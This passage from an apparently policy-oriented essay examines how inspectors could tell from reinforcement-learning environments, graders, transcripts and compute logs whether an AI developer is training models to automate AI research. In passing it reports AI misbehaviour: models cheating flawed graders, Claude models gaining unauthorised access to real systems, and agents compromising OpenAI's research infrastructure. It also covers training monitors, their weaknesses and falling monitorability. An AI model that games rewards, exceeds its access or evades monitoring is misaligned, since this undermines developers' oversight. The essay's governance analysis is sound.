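| Tokens | 7.9 billion | 12.8 billion | 62% |

A developer could accurately say that 96% of the tasks in this run were coding tasks, but an inspector who counted tokens would conclude that most of the run was AI research.

Token counts can mislead too, since under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a research task only 1% of the time, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of eight. The developer would then spend most of its tokens on research while the model learned mainly from the coding tasks. The token counts would still be good evidence of what the developer wanted, but the inspector would need the scores to judge what the model was learning.

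### Environment code and graders

A log may identify an environment only by a short name, so the inspector has to open the folder and read the grader to learn what it rewards. This would be slow if only people did it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, or about 1,100 hours over eleven 40-hour weeks. If they had done nothing but read tasks, at 15 minutes each, they would have finished about 4,400, less than a fifth of the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2.

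Reading a random sample would be more practical. If 1% of the tasks reward AI research, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). To estimate the share of training that went to research, the inspector should use the run log to sample tasks in proportion to their tokens. With 1,000 selections and a true share of 5%, the estimate would usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is precise enough to distinguish a few stray tasks from a large programme, provided the sample comes from a complete list.

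An AI system could read every task. Scher proposes that AI reviewers screen all the production and research code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents. The main difficulties he sees are that inspectors would have to confirm both that the review happens every time it should and that the AI reviewer is competent, hard to trick and not working against the inspection.

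Even an honest and capable AI reviewer would leave a lot of work for people. Suppose a run has 25,000 tasks, of which 250 reward AI research. A reviewer that recognises 95% of the research tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 238 research tasks and 495 ordinary ones. A person would have to check all 733, about two thirds of which would be wrongly flagged.

The code for some graders also reveals little about how they score. If a language model does the scoring, the code may only send it the attempt and collect a number. The scoring standard is then partly in the model's written instructions and partly in its weights, so the inspector would have to test it on sample answers to find out which ones it scores highly.

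### What the developers' own audits found

Some developers have reviewed their own environments, which is the best evidence that such a review is feasible. By spring 2026, Anthropic had an automated system that checked every environment before and during training runs. A person had to decide what to do about each flag, and Anthropic admits that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

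In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a common specification for environments and rewards, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair their work. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including broken tasks and graders that a model could cheat.

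Anthropic sorted its environments again in the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. For several weeks it paused the "higher-risk" environments for its unreleased models while it built a program to detect and block attempts to break out of them. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

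A large developer can therefore list its environments, freeze the list, and apply the same rules to every environment on it. An inspector would need all three. Anthropic could also pick out the dangerous environments without stopping the rest, so picking out those that reward AI research is probably feasible too. The common specification may be the most useful part for an inspector, because a program can find the reward more easily if every environment defines it the same way. A developer could add an entry stating which product or ability each task is meant to improve, and the inspector could compare that claim with the grader.

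Research tasks would still be harder to find than defects. A reviewer can prove that a grader is faulty by cheating it, but no such test shows why a developer wanted a task. Anthropic also had good reason to find its own defects, since they can damage its models, as its experiment with 80 flawed environments confirmed. But a developer under inspection might prefer to count doubtful tasks as ordinary coding. Even without that pressure, Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. Reviewers who knew that two thirds of their flags were wrong, as in the example above, could easily develop the same habit.

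Anthropic also discovered that, in a fraction of runs, it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments caused the error. An inspector who had read only the company's training policy would have wrongly believed that no such training took place, even though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Inspectors should therefore compare the environment code with records of what the training program did.

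### Transcripts and the cost of reading them

Transcripts show how a model carries out a task, which the instruction may not reveal. For example, a model might be told to "make this script faster", and only the transcript would show that the script pretrains a language model. A single frontier run can produce far more text than people could read, so any thorough review has to rely on AI.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company already uses AI to monitor its models during training. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.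 If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the models use to generate the text being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of training. The figure is high partly because OpenAI looks for dangerous behaviour, which could occur in any rollout. An inspector who wants to know what a task rewards could read far fewer rollouts. If the developer runs 64 attempts at each task and the inspector's program reads one of them, the reading would take about 0.3% of the compute used for rollouts at OpenAI's rate (20% ÷ 64). Reading a finished transcript differs from watching a model's internal activity, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but it would still be small compared with the compute used for training.

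OpenAI's monitoring has limits that would matter to an inspector. Until this summer, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all such RL runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a task in which the model only has to propose a research idea might not involve tools, so it might fall outside the requirement. Such tasks could be among the more revealing, because they can train research judgement directly.

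Transcripts may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower monitorability would make it harder to tell from a transcript whether a model is learning to judge experiments or has found a trick that satisfies the grader. It would interfere less with classifying the tasks, since the inspector could still read the instructions and the graders. Monitoring systems also have weaknesses, and METR reports that testers found new ones at both Anthropic and OpenAI this year.

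### Training that a register of environments would miss

Even if a developer kept a complete register of the RL environments in a run, with the code, the graders and the number of tokens, the model could have learned AI research through other methods that developers routinely use and the register doesn't cover.

Imitation is the clearest case. A developer might train a large model in research environments and then use its transcripts to train a smaller, cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues trained small models on GPT-5's. The register for the smaller model's RL run could list only coding and office tasks, even though the model had also been trained on transcripts of thousands of research projects. To find those transcripts, the inspector would need to know which model wrote each large set of transcripts in the training data and what tasks it was doing.

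Automatic generation causes a different problem, because one entry in the register may stand for thousands of tasks. A developer could run a generator like the one Zhou and colleagues built throughout a training run and adjust the tasks as the model improved. An inspector could get an idea of the range of possible tasks by reading the generator's code and instructions, but could see the tasks it actually produced only if the developer had saved them. Storing them need not be expensive, since a million tasks of one megabyte each would take up only a terabyte, though tasks with large datasets would need more.

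Models also learn from their users, through tasks built from user sessions or rewards based on user preferences. When the rewards come from preferences, the subjects depend largely on what users ask. If many users are machine-learning engineers, the model may get better at advising on experiments even though nobody at the company chose to train that skill. The register could record the share of conversations about machine learning, but users' privacy would limit how many an inspector could read.

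A register of training environments might also leave out those that a developer uses only to test its models or to do research directly. Both uses produce transcripts, and the developer may later train models on the best of them.

A developer could close most of these gaps by listing, for every stage after pretraining, each source of text or reward that changed the model's weights, with its origin and the number of tokens. Scher describes two tools that could make such a record more trustworthy. One is a ledger of the developer's code with cryptographic signatures, which auditors could check later. The other is a method for verifying that a developer used particular data to train a particular model, though the existing proposals need more research before inspectors could rely on them. Developers would also have to keep these records from the start, since reconstructing the origin of old training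 data could be very hard.

A developer trying to deceive inspectors could leave much larger gaps than these. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from the most informative records. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

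McCandlish's second reason is serious for anyone who wants to slow AI research, because a published set of good research environments would help other developers train their own automated researchers. Scher includes high-quality RL environments among the data that governments might want to keep from spreading. The tasks that would be the strongest evidence, such as those built on a developer's own pretraining code, would also reveal the most to other developers.

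The subject of an assessment may affect how much a company removes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That report covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. An inspection of research environments would be much closer in subject to the later assessment at Anthropic, so it would probably meet the same objections.

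When the evidence stays secret, the public has to trust the people who saw it. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Two competent inspectors could therefore disagree about the same environments, and nobody outside could tell who was right.

Rival states would find it even harder to accept each other's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers how states might verify five families of possible AI agreements. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says an ideal scheme would prove to one side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system of this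 kind that states could add to existing data centres. Checking how a developer uses its chips would not be enough to verify that no task rewarded producing better language models, because that depends on what the graders measure.

AI-assisted reading might avoid this problem. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could report only the findings that matter for compliance, without showing the code to human inspectors. For RL, it might report only that 5% of the tokens came from tasks that reward improving a language model. But both states would have to trust the reviewer, so each would want to examine it and confirm that it had seen the whole environment mix. They would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a research task.

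### Access that outside auditors have now

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) points out that companies still have considerable control over what auditors see, which risks they study and what they can tell the public.

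Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. An inspector with this access could probably examine environments and logs of runs, although a finding about tasks that change a model's architecture might be hard to publish in full.

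Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already have a joint business group, and Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that they should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Such independence would matter a great deal for questions of purpose, because the evidence is often ambiguous and an evaluator has to decide how far to believe the developer's explanation.

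OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work secretly against their developers. Its staff will therefore have to study what the training rewarded, as would an inspector looking for research environments.

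METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It can sample rollouts from the training and the relevant checkpoints, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed argue that the agreements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

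In July, METR had also proposed that outside investigators study serious incidents involving AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that the investigators would analyse training data and try to trace bad behaviour back to specific RL training. Tracing a skill such as choosing good experiments would require the same records: which tasks the model practised, how they were scored, and how much each contributed to training. METR could already use the rollouts from OpenAI's largest run to estimate the share that came from AI research tasks. But its agreement with OpenAI is about misalignment, so it would probably need the company's permission to make and publish that estimate.

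## How strongly a mix of environments points to a purpose

An inspector who can sample the rollouts from a training run can estimate what share came from AI research tasks. What that share reveals about the developer's purpose depends on the likelihood ratio, which here compares developers pursuing automated AI research with those that only sell coding products. After multiplying the starting odds by this ratio, as in the earlier examples, the inspector can convert the result into a probability:

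probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Odds of 1 (even odds) correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 80%.

In this section, a developer counts as pursuing automated AI research if it trains a model to take over a large part of the work of improving AI, whether it keeps the model or sells it. A company that trains agents to improve its customers' search rankings does not count.

### Common tasks and revealing tasks

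Suppose the inspector starts at even odds and reads every task in the run. The probabilities in the second and third columns are assumptions.

| What the inspector looks for | Chance of finding it if the developer pursues automated AI research | Chance if it only sells coding products | Likelihood ratio | Probability of pursuit after finding it | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
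| Some machine-learning tasks | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Tasks built on the developer's own training code | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 88% | 25% |

Finding some machine-learning tasks barely changes the inspector's initial estimate of 50%, because companies that only sell coding products need such tasks too. Tasks built on the developer's own training code should be much rarer among those companies, so finding them raises the estimate to about 88%.

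The numbers in the second row have some support. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expect realistic tests of the higher research skills to need training code, datasets and records of past experiments, and think the easiest way to get these is to copy a real research set-up. Training tasks for those skills would need the same material, and a developer's own code is the obvious source. But Toner and colleagues also note that AI research is the work that teams building models know best, so they naturally use some of it when developing and testing those models. A few such tasks could therefore turn up at a company with no plan to automate research.

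The result depends more on the 0.10 than on the 0.70. If 90% of developers pursuing automated research had such tasks, instead of 70%, the probability would rise only from 88% to 90%. If 35% of other developers had them, instead of 10%, the probability would fall to 67%. To estimate the 0.10 properly, an inspector would have to examine the training mixes of several companies that have no interest in automating research. No frontier developer seems to have published its full mix, so for now the 0.10 is a guess.

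Two competent inspectors could also guess differently because they disagree about how AI research works. At the workshop, some participants expected rapid automation and others an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain why evidence against its view would prove temporary. Inspectors could reduce this problem by writing down their probabilities before they open the records. They would still disagree, but none could adjust the numbers afterwards to fit what they found.

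### When the search finds nothing

Finding no tasks built on the developer's own training code lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or one third. Finding no machine-learning tasks at all would lower it slightly further, to 20%, but with these numbers only one developer in eight has none.

The calculation assumes that the inspector sees everything. Suppose instead that the search has a 40% chance of missing tasks that exist, perhaps because the model learned from another model's transcripts and the register doesn't list them. The chance of finding nothing is then:

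- If the developer pursues automated research: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58
- If it only sells coding products: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94

The probability now falls only to 38%. If a developer hides its research tasks well, the chance that the search misses them could be close to 100%, and finding none would then provide almost no reassurance. The evidence would also be weaker if coding skills transfer well to AI research, since the 0.70 would then be too high.

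### Findings that come from the same decision

Inspectors will usually find several things at once. Multiplying all the likelihood ratios together can make weak evidence look overwhelming, because the findings may share a cause. For example, a single decision to convert bugs from public Python projects into tasks could produce 20 machine-learning tasks. If an inspector counted each task as a separate finding with a ratio of 1.19, the combined ratio would be about 31 and the probability would be 97%.

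The number of tasks can be especially misleading when AI systems write them. An employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have made without them. An inspector who found a collection that large might be looking at one person's project.

The correct calculation asks how much a second finding adds once the inspector knows about the first:

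combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B among developers that have A

Suppose a developer has tasks built on its own training code, which have a ratio of 7 in the table, and sandboxes with several GPUs each. If 60% of developers pursuing automated research have such sandboxes and 10% of other developers do, the sandboxes have a ratio of 6 on their own. Multiplying 7 by 6 gives 42, which corresponds to a probability of 98% when starting from even odds.

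But tasks that run a developer's training code usually need GPUs, whatever the tasks are for. If, among developers with A, 80% of those pursuing automated research have B and 70% of the others do too, the second ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or 1.14. The combined ratio is then 8, and the probability is 89%, barely above the 88% from A alone.

An inspector should therefore group findings by the decision that probably produced them. The instruction, starter code and grader of one environment belong in one group, and so do hundreds of tasks from one generator. A hiring plan or a record of how the company's researchers use AI comes from a different part of the business, so it is more likely to add new evidence.

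### What counts as a share of the mix

In the earlier example with tokens, research's share of the mix depended on the unit partly because research tasks received more rollouts than coding tasks. Even with equal numbers of rollouts, the share can vary greatly by unit if each research rollout uses more computing power than a coding rollout.

A hypothetical run has 100,000 tasks, 2% of which are research tasks, and each task gets 64 rollouts. A research rollout is assumed to take 8 GPU-hours, including the experiments the model runs, and an ordinary rollout 0.1 GPU-hours.

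| Unit | Research | Ordinary | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Rollouts | 128,000 | 6,272,000 | 2% |
| GPU-hours | 1,024,000 | 627,200 | 62% |

At these rates of compute use, research would take up half of the GPU-hours if it made up only 1.2% of the tasks. That share depends heavily on how many GPU-hours each research rollout uses. It would fall to 40% at 3.3 GPU-hours, which is what a full-length attempt takes in Tian and Yang's version of the nanoGPT speedrun, and to 17% at 1 GPU-hour.

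Research's share of GPU-hours also depends on which hardware the developer counts. Suppose that 0.5 GPU-hours of each research rollout go to the model being trained, and the other 7.5 go to experiments on a separate cluster. A developer that left out the second cluster could report that research used 9% of the run's GPU-hours, rather than 62%. Both figures would be accurate, so an inspector has to know where the experiments ran and whether the total includes them.

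GPU-hours are probably the better guide to what a developer was willing to pay for, because someone has to approve a million GPU-hours, while one person with good AI tools can create a thousand tasks cheaply. But research tasks may take up a large share of GPU-hours partly because each one uses so many, even if the developer wants only a little practice in them. The inspector should compare the share with what a coding company would spend on the same number of research tasks, and also look at the number of tasks and rollouts.

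### Developers that announce the aim

So far the inspector has started at even odds, but some developers have stated their goals. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. By its own measurements, it has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

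OpenAI supports its claims with figures on how its staff use AI. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. These figures don't measure how much useful research the agents did. OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

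Anthropic has also published measurements of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

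| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| AL5, fully autonomous | The whole process, from identifying a problem to deploying a solution | None in any measured area |

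Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work carries risks. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that AI's role very likely grew, but the exact figures are uncertain.

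Other companies may have similar aims. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic as one of several companies focusing on recursive self-improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Predicting such a system is weaker evidence of intent than setting a date for building one.

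Companies can also exaggerate in their announcements. Toner and colleagues point out that they have some incentive to release information that supports a story investors like. But OpenAI has set a deadline and described its progress in detail, so an inspector could reasonably start with a very high probability that it is pursuing automated research. The next table applies the earlier assumed values of 0.70 and 0.10 to three starting probabilities.

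| Probability before the search | After finding tasks built on the developer's own training code | After a complete search that finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (the developer announces the aim) | 99.9% | 97% |
| 50% (the inspector has no idea) | 88% | 25% |
| 5% (the developer credibly denies it) | 27% | 2% |

In the top row, neither result changes the inspector's opinion much.

### What the mix could show about emphasis and timing

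If a developer announces that it is training AI to do AI research, an inspector could use its environments to learn which parts of research it is training for and when it started. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the agents' output went to research and infrastructure code. By August, other uses had grown, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

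If an inspector then saw a growing share of RL tasks that rewarded choosing between research directions, it would suggest that OpenAI was trying to teach its models the work they currently do least. The inspector could compare the timing of this growth with the March 2028 target. Toner and colleagues place such strategic work at the top of a ladder of research skills that starts with software engineering, and they warn that outsiders may see little evidence of progress in it until shortly before full automation. Training tasks could provide an earlier warning, because a developer builds them before its models have learned the skill.

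Environments could also help check why a developer wants an automated researcher. OpenAI argues that such a system could work on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. An inspector could count how many research tasks reward that work. But Chan and colleagues observe that safety is harder to measure than capabilities, which suggests that safety tasks are also harder to grade. A developer that cared a great deal about safety might therefore still have few of them.

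A mix recorded on one date can misrepresent a developer's emphasis. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Between then and 6 August, most of the computing power in RL experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. An inspector who looked only at those weeks would have got an unrepresentative picture of what OpenAI usually trains for.

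On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the Astra-class share of GPUs in the analysed RL workloads fell from roughly a quarter to about a tenth, while the total hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls are introduced. A sudden fall in research tasks on one model could therefore mean that the work has moved to another, so inspectors would need records for all of a developer's large models over several months.

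### Developers that deny the aim

Environments can be much more informative about a developer that denies pursuing automated research. In the bottom row of the table, finding tasks built on the developer's own training code raises the probability that it is pursuing such research from 5% to 27%. Most developers in that position would still be telling the truth, but the finding would justify a closer look.

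A denial may also change the likelihood ratio, because a lying developer would want to hide these tasks and an honest one would have little reason to build anything that could make it look like a liar. If an inspector would find the tasks at 40% of lying developers and 2% of honest ones, the ratio is 20. Finding them then raises the probability that the developer is lying from 5% to 51%, while finding none lowers it only to 3%.

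The inspector would still have to ask how the tasks got into the mix. If an honest developer automatically turned every bug in its private code into a task, the 2% figure would be too low. A developer could make its denial easier to verify by excluding its training code from such a system and recording the exclusion.

### Training a skill and using it

Even if an inspector correctly concludes that a developer is training a model to do AI research, the developer may not use the model that way. It might sell the model to other companies or restrict access to it while studying the risks. Conversely, a developer could automate much of its research with a general coding model that it never trained on research tasks.

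| | Agents do little of the developer's research | Agents do much of the developer's research |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no research environments | An ordinary coding company | General coding skill is enough for much of the work |
| Many research environments | The training has failed, is unfinished, or serves customers | The developer is training the skill and using it |

The published figures from OpenAI and Anthropic measure use. They would place both companies in the right-hand column but don't show which row either belongs in. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments as they adopted Codex, the company's coding agent, but the computing power available to them also grew. Neither company has published figures showing whether research environments made its agents more useful to researchers.

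The objection is right that an inspector can't infer from training tasks that AI is already doing a developer's research. It is less convincing about the future. Training a frontier model is slow and expensive, but a developer that has one can start using it for research almost immediately. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies often use new models before the public gets them, and competition will push companies to automate their work as fast as they can. A developer that had spent a million GPU-hours teaching a model to do research would need a strong reason not to use it for that.

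OpenAI also distinguishes developing research capabilities from pursuing rapid recursive self-improvement, which it says it should not necessarily do. It says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Two developers could train on identical tasks but differ on this point, with one requiring a person to approve each new training run and the other letting its models decide. An inspector would therefore need evidence about who makes those decisions, in addition to the environments.

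### Other measures of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI research has been automated and the effects of that automation. None requires an inspector to read RL tasks, so several could provide some of the evidence that environments don't.

| Metric | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | Whether the model has learned the skill | Existing tests mostly cover software engineering and are tidier than real research |
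| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from writing code to directing and checking AI | Time use also changes when company priorities change |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | AI can make people more valuable until automation is complete |
| Distribution of computing power | Whether the company uses more of it to run its own models internally | Companies still need systems to classify the uses |
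| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps choose which models to train or release | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Whether agents can take important steps alone | Permission to act doesn't show how often agents do so |

The last two would help most in determining who is in control. Chan and colleagues suggest companies could survey staff about AI's involvement whenever they approve a major training run. They rate this information as highly sensitive because it would reveal strategy, so a company might agree to share it only with government officials or auditors.

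Some measures could come from ordinary records. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal support channels have also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. This is modest evidence that agents have taken over part of the work, but it comes from a different source than token counts or training logs, and a company would have little reason to fake it.

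These metrics are more independent of the environment mix than a second finding from the same folder would be. They are not fully independent of each other, since giving researchers better agents would change a company's computing use, staff time and support requests together. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics because each has different weaknesses, but an inspector who does so has to avoid counting one change several times.

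The metrics would also give warning at different times. Toner and colleagues treat test scores as leading indicators and information about use inside companies as trailing ones, because a model has a skill before people rely on it. Staffing could change especially late if companies sideline people before they stop hiring. Research environments should appear before any of these, though some will belong to projects that fail.

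Monitors who see only released models are also at a disadvantage. Discussing METR's assessment of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that view hard to defend. An inspector who could see the training tasks for those internal models would not have had to wait for their release.

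## How proposed agreements would classify this training

An agreement to slow AI research would have to define in advance which training it restricts. Training that serves two purposes is especially hard to classify. Suppose a developer uses RL to train a coding model, partly on machine-learning engineering tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. It sells the model to customers like Meta's search team, and its own researchers use it to develop the next model. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the RL takes 10% of the company's computing power and the machine-learning tasks account for a fifth of that.

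Existing proposals would classify this test case very differently, because some depend on how much computing power a company uses, others on the subject of the research, and others on what the company does with the finished model.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants frontier companies to report regularly how they divide their computing power among categories of use. Outside auditors would check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists AI research and development, safety research, and running models for customers as example categories.

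The auditors would check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips in use. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. This applies even to rules that don't mention computing power, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally.

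He also warns that a rule that only delays training runs would let companies build up unused software improvements, leading to a burst of progress once training resumes. Research environments could add to this build-up, because a company waiting for approval could spend months writing tasks and testing them on an older model, then train on all of them at once. Disclosures would reveal some of this work, since testing the tasks uses chips.

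### How Dean and Larsen would log the test case

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) turns the idea into a detailed plan. A company would record every job on its chips in a database, along with the job's GPU-hours, user, chip type and time. Each job would belong to one of four types: research and development (R&D), external inference (running a model for customers), internal inference (running a model for the company itself), and monitoring.

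R&D entries also list the code and datasets, and link to any agent that started the job. Entries for internal inference record the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs the model launched. The company then converts the different chips to a common unit, and AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as any use of computing power that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. Their definitions give the following results for the test case.

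| Part of the test case | Type of job | Capabilities work? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | Internal inference | Yes |
| Updating the coding model's weights | R&D | Yes |
| Training small models as part of the tasks | R&D, linked to the agent that launched it | Yes |
| Customers using the finished model | External inference | No, unless the company trains on the results |
| The company's researchers using it to improve AI | Internal inference | Yes |
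| The company's researchers using it for safety work that does little for capabilities | Internal inference | No |

The plan treats the training the same way regardless of its commercial purpose. The whole 10% counts as capabilities work, including the four fifths of it unrelated to machine learning, so an auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company wanted a coding product or an automated researcher.

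The boundary between customers and the company's own researchers matters more, because a researcher could make capabilities work look like external inference by using the coding model through an ordinary customer account. Lifland raises a similar concern about rules that delay internal use. Auditors would have to check that models running for customers aren't doing research that gets back to the company.

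One R&D entry in Dean and Larsen's example log lists RL environments ("rl-envs-v2") as its data, next to a script called "evals.py". An auditor couldn't tell from these names what the tasks reward, and "evals.py" suggests that the job may be testing a model rather than training it. But the entry identifies the code and data, so an auditor with enough access could look up the graders.

The public would learn much less. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the work they classified as non-capabilities, since that is where a company would want to hide something. The test case would never be among those projects. It would be part of one large percentage, and readers could not tell whether the company had trained its model on spreadsheets or on AI research.

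### Whether product development should count

Companies would have a strong incentive to describe capabilities work as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield set three aims for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, this should hold even if companies reframe their work to avoid the definition, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

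Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep their access to models, because this spreads power and lets more people learn what the models can do. One of their exemptions is for "narrow product development", although they would consider dropping it if it proved too hard to apply.

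The developer in the test case would probably claim this exemption, since it has a real product and paying customers, and machine-learning engineers are a fairly narrow group. But a model that gets better at speeding up training can help build its own successor, which the definition is meant to restrict. Westover and Sheffield also consider it much worse to miss work that accelerates AI progress than to include work that doesn't. On that principle, the machine-learning tasks should count as capabilities work. The ordinary coding tasks probably should too, since faster engineering can speed up research even if the model has poor judgement.

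These proposals treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on computing, but it would leave out most of the work of designing environments. The employee who used AI tools to make a thousand RL environments may have needed few chips. The company could design as many research tasks as it liked, and the limit would apply mainly when it trained on them.

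### What a limit on capabilities work would cost

Dean and Larsen also want companies to move computing power from capabilities work to customers and safety. The blog version of their plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), gives two example disclosures with hypothetical figures.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
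| Work for customers that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% (implied by the total) |
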